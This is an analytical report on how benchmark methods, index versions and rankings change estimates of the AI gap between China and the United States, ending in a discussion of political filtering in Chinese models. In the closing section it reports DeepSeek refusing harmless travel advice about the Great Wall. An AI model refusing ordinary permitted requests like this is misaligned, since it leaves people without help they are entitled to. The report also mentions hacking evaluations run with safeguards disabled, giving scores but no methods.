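| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96 | 95 | 96 |

The Chinese model is level with the American ones in mathematics and far behind in hacking, puzzles and one programming test. Whether it is slightly or badly behind overall depends on how an evaluator combines these scores. A plain average counts a point gained on a nearly solved test the same as a point gained on a hard one.

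CAISI used an approach inspired by item response theory, which comes from educational testing. The method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In the version CAISI chose, the probability that a model solves a task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

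Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. When they are equal, the model has an even chance of success. The odds, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ). If two models attempt the same task, the ratio of their odds is e^(θ₁ − θ₂), because the difficulty cancels. A given gap in ability therefore implies the same ratio of odds on every task.

CAISI rescaled the abilities so that every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 12.5 times as high (3^2.3). Each score has a margin of error of 28 points, which gives a range of roughly 10 to 16 times if the errors are independent. GPT-5.5 should solve 58 per cent of tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 10 per cent chance of solving, 93 per cent of those where DeepSeek's chance is 50 per cent, and 99 per cent of those where it is 90 per cent.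 The gap almost disappears on easy tasks, which is why it is hard to see in school-style mathematics.

The ratio of 12.5 does not match the ratios in the raw scores. On CAISI's hacking test, success rates of 71 and 32 per cent give an odds ratio of about 5, and PUMaC gives 1. This is partly because benchmarks include tasks that both models solve easily and tasks that neither can do, which bring their overall scores closer together. The formula also uses a single number for a model's ability, which poorly describes a model that equals its rivals in mathematics but trails them badly in hacking. The 12.5 is therefore an average over fields, and the ratio in any one field may differ from it.

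The average depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. CAISI gave the five fields equal weight, so among the nine benchmarks reported for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the only hacking test counts as much as three mathematics tests combined. That is reasonable for an agency concerned with security, but someone who wanted a mathematics tutor would give mathematics more weight and find a much smaller gap.

To measure the gap in months, CAISI used 16 benchmarks to place 35 models on the ability scale, then drew a line through each country's successive leading models. The Chinese line reached each level about eight months after the American one. A direct comparison gives nearly the same gap, since DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025.

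Arena and CAISI both report gaps in Elo points, but Arena's 39 points reflect the odds that a person prefers one answer to another, while CAISI's 460 reflect the odds of completing a task. Comparing the two figures therefore can't show that the gap grew between March and May.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's figure of seven months comes from its Epoch Capabilities Index, which also uses item response theory but works from whole benchmarks rather than single tasks. Each benchmark has a difficulty, which is the ability a model needs to score 50 per cent, and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise with ability. The analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers this index because it relies less on hand-picked weights and can rate models that have taken different tests, although someone still has to choose which benchmarks to include.

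The ECI scale also has an arbitrary zero. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) explains that Epoch AI set OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. A score of 158 therefore doesn't mean that a model is 5 per cent better than GPT-5.

On this index, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. The three-year average is a poor guide to the gap in any one month, and the range is wide enough to include nearly every other estimate made in 2026.

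Epoch AI found shorter lags for open-weight models. An earlier estimate was three months, or about seven ECI points. The figure since January 2026 is four months, or eight points, which Epoch AI compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart, so eight points can represent four months or about twice that, depending on whether one measures the time between a closed model and the open model that matches it, or the time one company took to gain eight points.

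Epoch AI also re-estimates every model's score as new results come in. In a data set that runs to December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 152.9 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6. In a later data set that includes models from May 2026, they scored 150.9 and 146.5. The gap between the same two models fell from 8.3 points to 4.5.

### Looking back and looking forward

A lag in months can be measured backward or forward. The backward-looking lag is the time since the leader reached the follower's current level. The forward-looking lag is a forecast of the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. The two are equal only if both sides improve at the same rate. scaling01 estimated that Anthropic's models were gaining 18.1 ECI points a year and Moonshot AI's 13.8. At those rates, an eight-point gap would be a backward-looking lag of 5.3 months, the time Anthropic takes to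 gain eight points, and a forward-looking lag of seven months, the time Moonshot takes.

For Kimi K3, launched on 16 July 2026, the analyst calculated several backward-looking lags.

| Way of counting | Artificial Analysis index | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|
| To the American models just above and below | 1.2–1.6 months | 4.4–5.3 months |
| Between fitted trend lines | 2.9 months | 6.1 months |

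Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, calculates its index as a weighted average of scores on several benchmarks. The first row gives a range because developers release models at intervals, so a new Chinese model seldom has exactly the same score as an American one. On the ECI, Kimi K3 scored between GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March. The lag is 5.3 months counting from the weaker model's release and 4.4 months from the stronger one's. Trend lines don't depend on particular release dates in this way, but they smooth over real changes of pace, and a model that really beat the trend would look further behind than it was.

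The ECI score for Kimi K3 was preliminary, since scaling01 computed it from a few benchmarks before Epoch AI had published one. Even so, the choice of index changes the estimated gap by about three months, more than the choice of counting method does.

The forward-looking estimate of the gap was eleven months, with a range of about nine to 14. It ran from the April release of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had made available through a programme called Project Glasswing, to March 2027, when the Chinese trend line would reach the 161 that scaling01 gave the model on the ECI. By the other definition, Kimi K3 was about six months behind, on the same scale and in the same week. If the trend lines are extended further, the Chinese one overtakes the American one in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never does on the ECI.

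Even the starting date for measuring the gap is open to argument. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before its release. On the Chinese side, Moonshot AI began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, on 23 October and published its weights on 4 November, so a comparison of open-weight models could use either date.

Some analysts avoid trend lines by choosing a threshold score and measuring how long after closed models open models reached it. This method also requires judgement. In a comment on *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a reader calculated that one possible result for DeepSeek V4 Pro would put it five months behind if matched with models from November 2025, but eight or nine months behind if matched with the models just below them. The post's author agreed that some thresholds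 were judgement calls.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the change of index

The clearest example of a scoring method changing a model's assessment is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI built by further training Kimi K3. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Artificial Analysis scored it at 55 on launch day, behind Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of several other leading American models. He called it the first time a model with open weights, or about to have them, had scored so highly against the frontier. Four days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored the same model at 46.

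The model had not changed. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* lists the score of 55 under version 4.3.2 of the index and the 46 under version 5.0. By early December the reported score was 46 to 47. The extra point probably came from version 5.0.1, which regraded every model on one physics benchmark. Artificial Analysis' version history lists a late-November score under that version.

| Model | Version 4.3.2 (23 October) | Version 5.0 (27 October) | Change |
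|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 58 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 53 | 57 | +4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 53 | 50 | −3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 55 | 46 | −9 |

The gap between the best American model and the best Chinese one grew from three points to 12. The Chinese model's score fell from 55 in October to 47 in November because the index changed, although the model had not got worse. Index changes also distort longer comparisons. Kimi K3 scored 57 in July, according to Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026), and its improved successor scored two points lower in October because the company had revised the index several times in between.

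Moonshot AI's own results explain much of the drop. ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reprints the company's table comparing its model with American and Chinese rivals. Version 5.0 added Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific research tasks, with a weight of 15 per cent. Moonshot reported 38.1 for its model on that test and 68.1 for GPT-6 Astra. The new version also replaced a broad exam, on which the two models scored almost the same, with a refined set of 1,000 questions weighted at 10 per cent. Moonshot reported 39.4 for its model on the refined set and 65.8 for GPT-6 Astra. These two tests alone would put Kimi K3.1 Pro about seven index points behind GPT-6 Astra, out of a total difference of 11. Artificial Analysis had also dropped an office-work test on which Kimi K3.1 Pro was well ahead of GPT-6 Astra.

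The new index gives more weight than the old one to science and private questions, and less to office tasks and public tests. Neither version is the correct one. The company itself says the index "may not apply directly to every use case". Critics had attacked the weights before. In July, scaling01 objected that agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58 per cent of the index, and said it measured everyday usefulness rather than general ability.

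In October, Artificial Analysis launched a second scale, the Progress Index, to track capability over time. On that index, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched an American closed model within 93 days, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Amazon's Ergo, an American model, took 177 days to match Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. If the 93 days end at Kimi K3.1 Pro's launch on 23 October, the lag to the publication of its weights was 105 days. The 93-day figure measures the lag behind one model that Moonshot has already matched, so it does not show how long Moonshot will need to reach Claude Opus 5.5.

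Agent Arena's ranking was less flattering. It uses signals from real working sessions, such as failed commands and users' complaints and corrections, instead of votes between two answers. It placed Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall, based on more than 17,500 sessions, ITHome reports.

China's position in these comparisons also rested heavily on one company, Moonshot. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, Moonshot reported 65.7 for its own model, 42.3 for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and 41.8 for GLM-5.3 from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). If Moonshot had released its model a few months later, most estimates of China's gap with the United States in autumn 2026 would have been noticeably larger.

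### Who chooses the tests

How far DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed American models depended on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, it was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old, but on CAISI's benchmarks it matched GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on one science benchmark and did not accuse the company of inventing results.

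Moonshot AI published 35 benchmark results for Kimi K3. The model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 benchmarks involved images or agent tasks, as scaling01 pointed out, and none tested hacking, biology, chemistry or serious mathematics. When Epoch AI tested Kimi K3 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematical problems, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

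Moonshot's table for Kimi K3.1 Pro was longer and fairer, and included tests that the model clearly lost. Kimi beat Claude Opus 5.5 on 21 of the 42 benchmarks that had scores for both models. Five of the 42 are internal tests that Moonshot designed, and its model won all five. It won 16 of the other 37. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public test, Artificial Analysis independently measured a score of 67.2, higher than the 65.7 Moonshot had reported.

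Hacking was the most important subject missing from the July list. The British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which uses 41 real flaws in part of the Chrome browser and measures how far a model gets towards exploiting each one. The leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent and Kimi K3 32.2, according to The Decoder. The American models took full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, the American models reached step 28.5 on average and Kimi K3 step 17, though it completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The testers had switched off the safeguards around the American models, so the results describe what those models can do rather than what a customer could get from them.

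In October, Moonshot reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 74.7 on ExploitBench. If the two tests were run the same way, a Chinese model had come close to July's American average in about three months. Moonshot reported a score of 100 for GPT-6 Astra, so American models had also improved and were still ahead.

Contamination, where a model has seen a benchmark's questions in training, biases results in the same direction as choosing favourable tests. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an audit of 255 studies of ChatGPT which found that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million benchmark samples to the models in a single year. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found open ones four to six months behind closed ones on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private tests. Contamination could explain the larger gap on private tests, but so could developers training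 hard on the kinds of task that public tests contain, or private tests covering harder work.

Outsiders cannot check private tests, so readers have to trust that the questions are fair and that the settings gave every model a reasonable chance. CAISI built PortBench and has not published it, though it has promised a full description later. Artificial Analysis now bases 60 per cent of its index on private questions or hidden answers. Settings matter a good deal, and CAISI says its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of different instructions, software and limits on how much text a model may process.

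CAISI, which is part of the US Commerce Department, also has a national stake, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that it probably has a political agenda. An agency with that interest could choose tests that make Chinese models look weak without falsifying any scores. CAISI's chart showed American models pulling away, while the Artificial Analysis index showed a roughly constant gap.

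Several facts count against a strong version of this suspicion. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results and ran DeepSeek's model with the developer's recommended settings. It also reported, in DeepSeek's favour, that the model was cheaper to run than a comparable American one on five of seven benchmarks. Most importantly, the LessWrong post's private tests, which had no government involvement, showed a lag of eight to ten months for open models. The suspicion has more force against the choice of fields and their weights, which careful testing cannot make neutral.

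Academic research does little to settle these disputes because it is usually out of date. Gringras and Salahshoor examined 18,574 papers that evaluated language models and found that the typical paper tested a model 10.45 ECI points below the best one available at the time. That gap is larger than the eight points between the best open-weight and closed models in 2026.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

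Every estimate compares models that people outside the developer could use, so public tests understate the American lead if American companies hold back stronger models. In July the analyst scaling01 thought this was happening, writing that Anthropic and OpenAI had presumably finished Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6, and that nobody would be talking about China catching up if the companies had released them. The analyst added that American companies test more thoroughly for safety before release, which could hide another month of their lead.

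The October results supported the forecast that stronger American models would end the talk of catching up on only one of two versions of the Artificial Analysis index. Both models were on the market by then. Each scored 53 on version 4.3.2, two points below Kimi K3.1 Pro, but on version 5.0 GPT-6 Astra led the Chinese model by 11 points.

Chinese companies also have unreleased models, and no public evidence shows whether they hold back more or less than American companies do. The gap between the two countries' unreleased models could therefore be larger or smaller than the gap between their released ones. A delay before release, whether for safety tests in California or political review in Beijing, adds to the measured lag of the country that waits. This is because benchmarks date a model from its release, when it may already have existed for months.

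### What holds under every method

An American model was the strongest overall throughout 2026, according to Arena, CAISI, Epoch AI and both versions of the Artificial Analysis index. Even on the 35 tests Moonshot chose for Kimi K3, the model beat Claude Fable 5 on only 12. Chinese models did lead on particular tasks. For instance, Kimi K3 placed ahead of every American model in a popular ranking for building web pages.

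The backward-looking lag was a matter of months, and no estimate reaches two years. Estimates specific to 2026 range from just over one month to ten months. The widest range comes from *What comes next with open models*, in the newsletter Interconnects, which says open models have always been six to 18 months behind the best closed ones.

Chinese models also came closer to American ones on public tests of mathematics and coding than on private tests or tests of hacking. CAISI's results, the joint British and American tests and the LessWrong comparison all suggest this, and the gap on the Artificial Analysis index widened when the index moved towards private questions.

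Sources disagree on whether the gap was closing. The British institute's estimate for open models fell from 6–10 months at the start of 2025 to 4–7 months, while Epoch AI's estimate rose from three months to four. CAISI's chart also showed the gap growing, as did the LessWrong post, which found it smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025.

Kimi K3's lag differed by about three months between two respected indexes, so these measurements could not reliably detect a content rule that delayed Chinese developers by two or three months, though all of them would show a delay of years.

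## Rankings of institutions and countries

Rankings of countries and institutions compare totals of papers, patents, models or money, so they could reveal damage that benchmarks of individual models miss, such as a fall in research. But the order depends on what is counted. The table shows seven measures from the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI).

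| Measure | Period | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's AI papers | 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% |
| Share of citations to AI papers | 2024 | 20.6% | 12.6% |
| Share of AI patents granted | 2024 | 74.2% | 12.1% |
| Papers among the 100 most cited | 2024 | 41 | 46 |
| Share of citations to AI patents | 2010–24 | 29.8% | 51.9% |
| Notable AI models | 2025 | 35 | 59 |
| Private AI investment | 2025 | $12.4 billion | $285.9 billion |

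China leads in papers, citations and patents, and the United States leads on the other four measures. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported on the same survey under the headline *China leads in AI publications, patents* (2026), which omits the measures on which the United States leads.

The investment gap of 23 to one overstates the difference in spending. Stanford HAI says private investment probably understates China's total, because government funds also put money into AI. The figure also seems to omit much of what large companies spend on themselves. Alibaba alone plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, according to *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (2026), given to a committee of the US House of Representatives. That is almost $18 billion a year, more than the private investment figure for all of China. The United States still leads, since its four largest cloud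 companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026.

### What paper rankings count

The Nature Index, compiled by the group that owns the journal *Nature*, covers papers in a chosen list of journals. Its main measure, Share, splits the credit for each paper among its authors and adds up the fractions for each institution and country. If two of a paper's three authors work in the United States and one works in China, the United States gets two thirds of a point and China one third. Stanford HAI would give each country a full point. Stanford HAI's method favours countries whose researchers often write papers with foreigners, and China's AI research was relatively cut off from American-led networks, according to Ling in the South China Morning Post. China leads Stanford HAI's paper count despite this disadvantage, which makes the lead more convincing.

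In the 2026 Nature Index, the Chinese Academy of Sciences came first, Zhejiang University second and Harvard third. Nine of the top ten institutions were Chinese, according to Research Information's *China extends lead in Nature Index global research rankings*. Among universities, Zhejiang took first place from Harvard, which had held it since the index began in 2014, and Tsinghua University came third, as Shi reported in *China's Zhejiang University tops Harvard in Nature Index world academic rankings* (2026).

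The 2026 edition also changed its list of journals, adding 17 in applied science, 15 in social science and the proceedings of one conference, according to Xinhua's *China leads latest Nature Index rankings, highlighting growing scientific strength* (2026). Institutions may have moved up or down without publishing any more or less than before. The additions may not all have helped China, because the United States leads in the social sciences. China's Share had already risen by 17 per cent in 2024, before the change, according to the publisher's press release, *Data released in this year's independent Nature Index Research Leaders tables* (2025).

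These results cover science in general, so they are weak evidence about AI. In a separate Nature Index comparison of AI research from 2019 to 2023, the United States was still the leading country, although six of the ten fastest-rising institutions were Chinese.

CSRankings, which compares computer science departments, is closer to the subject. It counts papers at selective conferences, where computer scientists publish much of their best work, and gives each paper one point, split evenly among its authors. It avoids citation counts because they change quickly, and because services such as Google Scholar confuse authors with similar names and are open to manipulation. It combines subfields by taking the geometric mean of a department's points in each, according to CSRankings' *FAQ*.

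The geometric mean favors departments with balanced scores. Suppose department A has 90 points in computer vision and 10 in language processing, while B has 40 in each. A has more points in total (100 against 80), but B ranks higher because its geometric mean is √(40 × 40) = 40, while A's is √(90 × 10) = 30. A ranking based only on computer vision would put A far ahead.

Two universities were reported at the top of the 2026 AI ranking. On 21 January, Peking University's *PKU Dominates in Artificial Intelligence in the 2026 CSRankings* (2026) announced first place in the CSRankings sections on artificial intelligence and computer vision. Eight days later, *China's Tsinghua University named world's best for AI* (Ngo, 2026) put Tsinghua first, Peking second and Carnegie Mellon University, the top American institution, third. The second report may have combined more subfields than the first,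 in which case both could be right.

Other ranking methods give different results. The Shanghai-based consultancy ShanghaiRanking placed Toronto third in the world for AI, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T ranks third globally in artificial intelligence* (2025). Toronto was not in the CSRankings top ten that Ngo described, which included seven mainland Chinese universities, Carnegie Mellon, and one university each from Singapore and South Korea.

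The cryptographer Matthew Green made the more basic objection in Cryptography Engineering's *A few thoughts on CSRankings.org* (2017) that people build careers around whatever a ranking measures. He knew colleagues who had moved their families across the country over a two-point difference in another ranking. If universities reward staff for conference papers, the number of papers will rise whether or not the research improves. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, partly avoids this problem in its Critical Technology Tracker by comparing countries' shares of the most-cited 10 per cent of papers in each technology.

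Conference shares also depend on who counts as Chinese. Chan told Congress that up to half of the researchers represented at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022 were Chinese. He took the figure from a Carnegie Endowment study of whether top Chinese researchers had stayed in the United States, so it appears to include Chinese people working for American institutions.

### Influence, secrecy and delay

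Some papers and patents influence later work far more than others. America's share of citations to AI papers in 2024 was 1.7 times its share of papers, while China's was 1.2 times. The two countries differ more on patents. Ten years after publication, about 44 per cent of Chinese AI patents had no citations from later patents, compared with 19 per cent of American ones. But patent citations are a rough guide to influence, because inventors mostly cite patents from their own country.

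China has also been gaining in influential research. In 2021 it contributed to 33 of the year's 100 most-cited AI papers and the United States to 64. By 2024 the figures were 41 and 46. China's largest annual gain, from 34 to 41, came in 2024, the first full year of the Interim Measures. This is mild evidence against a harmful effect on research, but it is a weak test of the Measures because they exempt research that companies and universities do not offer to the public.

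The most-cited papers are now a weaker guide to the strongest models. Companies contributed to 19 of the top 100 papers in 2022 and only six in 2024, yet they built 91 per cent of the notable models of 2025. Developers released 81 of that year's 102 notable models without their training code. A company that stops publishing its methods falls in rankings based on papers, even if its research is improving. These rankings probably omit more American than Chinese work, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the companies that disclose least.

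Missing information about authors also distorts national shares. Stanford HAI could not assign a country to 39 per cent of AI papers from 2024. If those papers came from the same mix of countries as the rest, China's share would be about 29 per cent and America's about 12. America's share fell by three points in 2024, when the unknown category jumped, so incomplete records may explain part of the fall. The count covers only papers in English.

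China's internet controls directly distort one of the measurements. Stanford HAI used to locate users of the code-sharing site GitHub by internet address. This put many Chinese developers in the wrong place, because they use virtual private networks, which can get round the Great Firewall and make a computer appear to be in another country. Stanford HAI now relies on the location that Chinese users give in their profiles, but the measurement still misses developers who share code on Chinese sites such as Gitee.

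The survey's talent ranking leaves out China because its data supplier identifies only people outside China. The ranking puts the United States first, with about 220,500 leading AI authors and inventors, and India second, with 50,500. The survey's statement that the United States has more AI talent than any other country therefore lacks the most important comparison, which is with China.

All these counts lag, so they are poor at detecting the effects of recent policy. The newest papers and patents in the 2026 survey date from 2024, so it cannot show how China's research responded to the labelling rules of September 2025 or to anything since. The investment and model counts run to 2025.

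### Why 50 models against 30 became 59 against 35

Stanford HAI counts notable models using a database that Epoch AI compiles by hand. Epoch AI lists a model if, for example, it advanced the state of the art, is historically important or is highly cited. A model counts for a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it works at an institution there, so one model can count for several countries.

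The 2026 survey exists in two versions. The April version of its first chapter, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), reports 50 American and 30 Chinese notable models released in 2025, based on a 12 February copy of Epoch AI's database. The reissued version uses a 22 April copy and gives 59 and 35 for the same year, the figures that the Barron's article in Mint printed in August. The numbers changed because Epoch AI kept updating its 2025 records after the year ended.

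New entries explain only part of the change. The total for 2025 rose by seven, from 95 to 102 models, but the credits for the countries in Stanford HAI's chart rose by 18, from 89 to 107. Seven new models could add 18 credits only if most of them had authors in two or more countries, so Epoch AI probably also filled in or corrected the countries of models it had already listed. The ratio between the two leading countries barely changed, from 1.67 to 1.69.

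Revisions matter more when people compare years. *Quantifying the AI Gap* (Li and Yin, 2025) records that the 2025 edition of the survey counted 40 American and 15 Chinese models for 2024. The April 2026 chapter describes counts of 50 and 30 for 2025 as a decline in both countries, so the survey must have raised its 2024 counts above those numbers since the earlier edition, at least doubling China's. A reader who compared the old figure of 15 for 2024 with the new figure of 35 for 2025 would conclude that Chinese output had more than doubled, when the survey reported a fall.

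The count also reflects how often companies release models rather than how strong the models are. OpenAI had 20 notable models in 2025, Alibaba 11, Anthropic seven and Moonshot AI three. Yet Anthropic had the top-rated model on Arena the following March, and Moonshot had China's best results later that year. If a content rule led a Chinese company to release one strong model instead of four weaker ones, China would fall in this ranking without falling behind in ability.

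### Composite indexes and their weights

A composite index is a weighted sum of a country's scores on several indicators. Stanford HAI's Global AI Vibrancy Tool calculates one for 36 countries and lets users choose the weights. The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index combines digital infrastructure, workers' skills and labour policy, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. It estimates how ready an economy is to use AI, so a country can score well without building any models. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review that analyses figures from the IMF, the OECD and the World Bank, treats indicators of policy and infrastructure as enabling conditions. These indicators do not show whether institutions use their resources well.

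The United States scored 68.1 points and China 59.4 on Li and Yin's index. Research and industry each count for 20 per cent of the score, technical performance and talent for 15 per cent each, and AI for science, policy and governance, and social impact for 10 per cent each. Li and Yin set these weights by combining expert judgement with data.

The policy and social categories, each worth up to 10 points, show how much the weights matter. In policy and governance, the United States earned 8.9 and China 5.3. In social impact, which reflects how widely people use and accept AI, China earned 7.0 and the United States 4.1. If policy and governance counted for nothing and social impact counted double, the American total would be 68.1 − 8.9 + 4.1 = 63.3 and the Chinese total 59.4 − 5.3 + 7.0 = 61.1. The American lead would shrink from 8.7 points to 2.2.

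| Weighting | China | United States | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Yin's weights | 59.4 | 68.1 | 8.7 |
| Social impact 20%, policy 0% | 61.1 | 63.3 | 2.2 |
| Social impact 0%, policy 20% | 57.7 | 72.9 | 15.2 |
| All seven categories equal | 60.6 | 68.3 | 7.7 |

The size of the United States' lead over China depends on Li and Yin's weights, but the order of the two countries is less sensitive to them. The United States leads in six of the seven categories, and equal weights change the result by only one point. For China to draw level, social impact would need about 31 per cent of the weight, with the other categories reduced in proportion. Few people would defend an index like that as a measure of AI development, so the finding that the United States was ahead is fairly safe.

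The policy category makes the index unsuitable for judging whether regulation slows AI. Li and Yin give the United States credit for a more mature governance framework, citing a sharp increase in federal and state action on AI legislation. More legislation can therefore raise a country's score before it affects companies. They also mark China down for gaps in its regulation, although Sheehan considers China's AI rules the most extensive in the world.

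### Using the American lead for and against regulation

Politicians use comparisons like these to support policies that the figures do not test. After CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department runs CAISI, said that American AI dominated and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The test results supported his claim about performance, but whether foreign models are safe to rely on is a separate question.

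President Trump cited the US lead as a reason not to regulate when he cancelled the first version of his order on testing AI models. Sheehan calls competition with China the constant refrain of people who oppose AI regulation, and expects them to use it against any stronger law. By contrast, the Barron's article cited Stanford HAI's findings of 35 Chinese models and an "effectively closed" performance gap as signs that China's industry had stayed competitive under heavy rules.

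In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that democracies can slow AI development only as far as American companies' lead over authoritarian countries, above all China, allows. If they slow more than that, he argues, Chinese projects will overtake them. He therefore wants democracies to keep the lead as large as possible so that they have room to proceed carefully.

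If American companies had a seven-month lead, a slowdown that delayed them by four months would leave them three months ahead. This calculation is simple only if people agree on the size of the lead, and estimates in 2026 ranged from about one month to ten. The effect also depends on what a policy delays, because a company waiting for a test before release can keep training its next model.

Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the AI governance organisation GovAI, questioned this reasoning in the newsletter ChinaTalk in December 2026. She had asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States needed to be before it could regulate the pace of AI, and nobody had a clear answer. Judging by American policy, the implicit answer was that a larger lead is always better. She argues that the problem is more one of anxiety about losing a race than of capability, and that "get ahead first" could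 become a permanent argument against regulating the pace of development.

In her view, weaker claims about Chinese advantages add to that anxiety. People mistake the government's ambitions for achievements and resources for useful capability, and they treat a few striking examples as typical. Electricity is her clearest example. China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and China has less per person. More importantly, extra power does not help a developer who lacks the advanced chips and memory to use it.

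She also doubts that China has a data advantage. Only about 1.1 per cent of web content is in Chinese, and platforms such as WeChat keep their text from outside companies, so Chinese and American developers do most of their pre-training on the same, largely Western, internet. Pre-training also matters less than it did. She cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pre-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing would fall from 67 per cent in early 2024 to 7 per cent by late 2026, while post-training's share would rise from 5 to 55 per cent.

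Talent is the most contested part of Qian's case. Chik's *Chinese universities surpass US rivals in AI ranking* suggested that Chinese universities' rise in a count of AI papers could help explain DeepSeek's success, since the company had relied on local graduates. Qian replies to such arguments that a few prominent returnees do not amount to a brain drain. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Leading Chinese companies also pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do, and DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic at the end of 2025.

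The study of 100 researchers followed people who had already moved to the United States, so it cannot show how many younger ones now stay in China. Stanford HAI found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the last year. DeepSeek challenged American laboratories with a small staff, which also weakens the comparison of headcounts. Qian's better reply is that even a real loss of talent would take effect too slowly to change the frontier during a limited slowdown.

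Chan makes a stronger case for using measures other than frontier capability. He agrees that the United States would have the decisive advantage if only computing power and the most capable models mattered. But he thinks China is competing in several areas at once, including cheaper models, wide adoption and robots. Chinese open-weight models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and the Chinese manufacturer Unitree says it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

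Qian accepts that adoption matters but denies that it is a reason to keep racing at the frontier. Her argument is persuasive for policies that limit only the training or release of the most powerful new models, because American companies could still sell and use the models they already have. It would be weaker for a rule like China's review, which also covers ordinary chatbots and could slow adoption directly.

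## What political filtering costs a model

Political filtering means following political rules by removing text from a model's training data, training the model to refuse or reframe, or blocking its answers. Comparisons between countries cannot isolate its effect on a model's ability, so it is better to change how one model handles politics and test it again. Developers have done this at least three times with DeepSeek-R1. By their own figures, the changes greatly altered its answers about Chinese politics but barely affected its general ability.

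### Where developers filter and what they pay

Filtering the training data costs a developer little money and doesn't slow the finished model's answers. But the model loses knowledge, and the loss can extend beyond politics to anything else on the deleted pages. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu quote a 2025 report in which China's internet regulator said the developer BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and set strict standards for collecting web pages.

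Filtering in post-training takes extra computing power. Baptista reported for Reuters that Huawei used 1,000 of its Ascend chips to retrain DeepSeek-R1 for Chinese content rules. That is a small fraction of what pre-training a frontier model requires, and a developer can mix political examples into post-training that it would do anyway. The larger risk is to the model's ability, because teaching it to decline one question can also change how it handles others.

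A live filter, which checks questions and answers while people use the service, doesn't change the model's weights, so it cannot make the model worse at mathematics. But the developer pays to run it with every use, and replies slow down if the service holds each answer back until the check finishes. It can also interrupt people. Pan and Xu found that some questions to Baidu's Ernie Bot ended the conversation and erased it from the chat history.

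Filters can also block harmless requests. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, point out that a live filter affects only the developer's own service, while restrictions in the weights are present in every copy of the model. A foreign company that downloads a Chinese open-weight model therefore avoids the live filter but keeps the effects of filtered data and post-training.

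### What Chinese models refuse and distort

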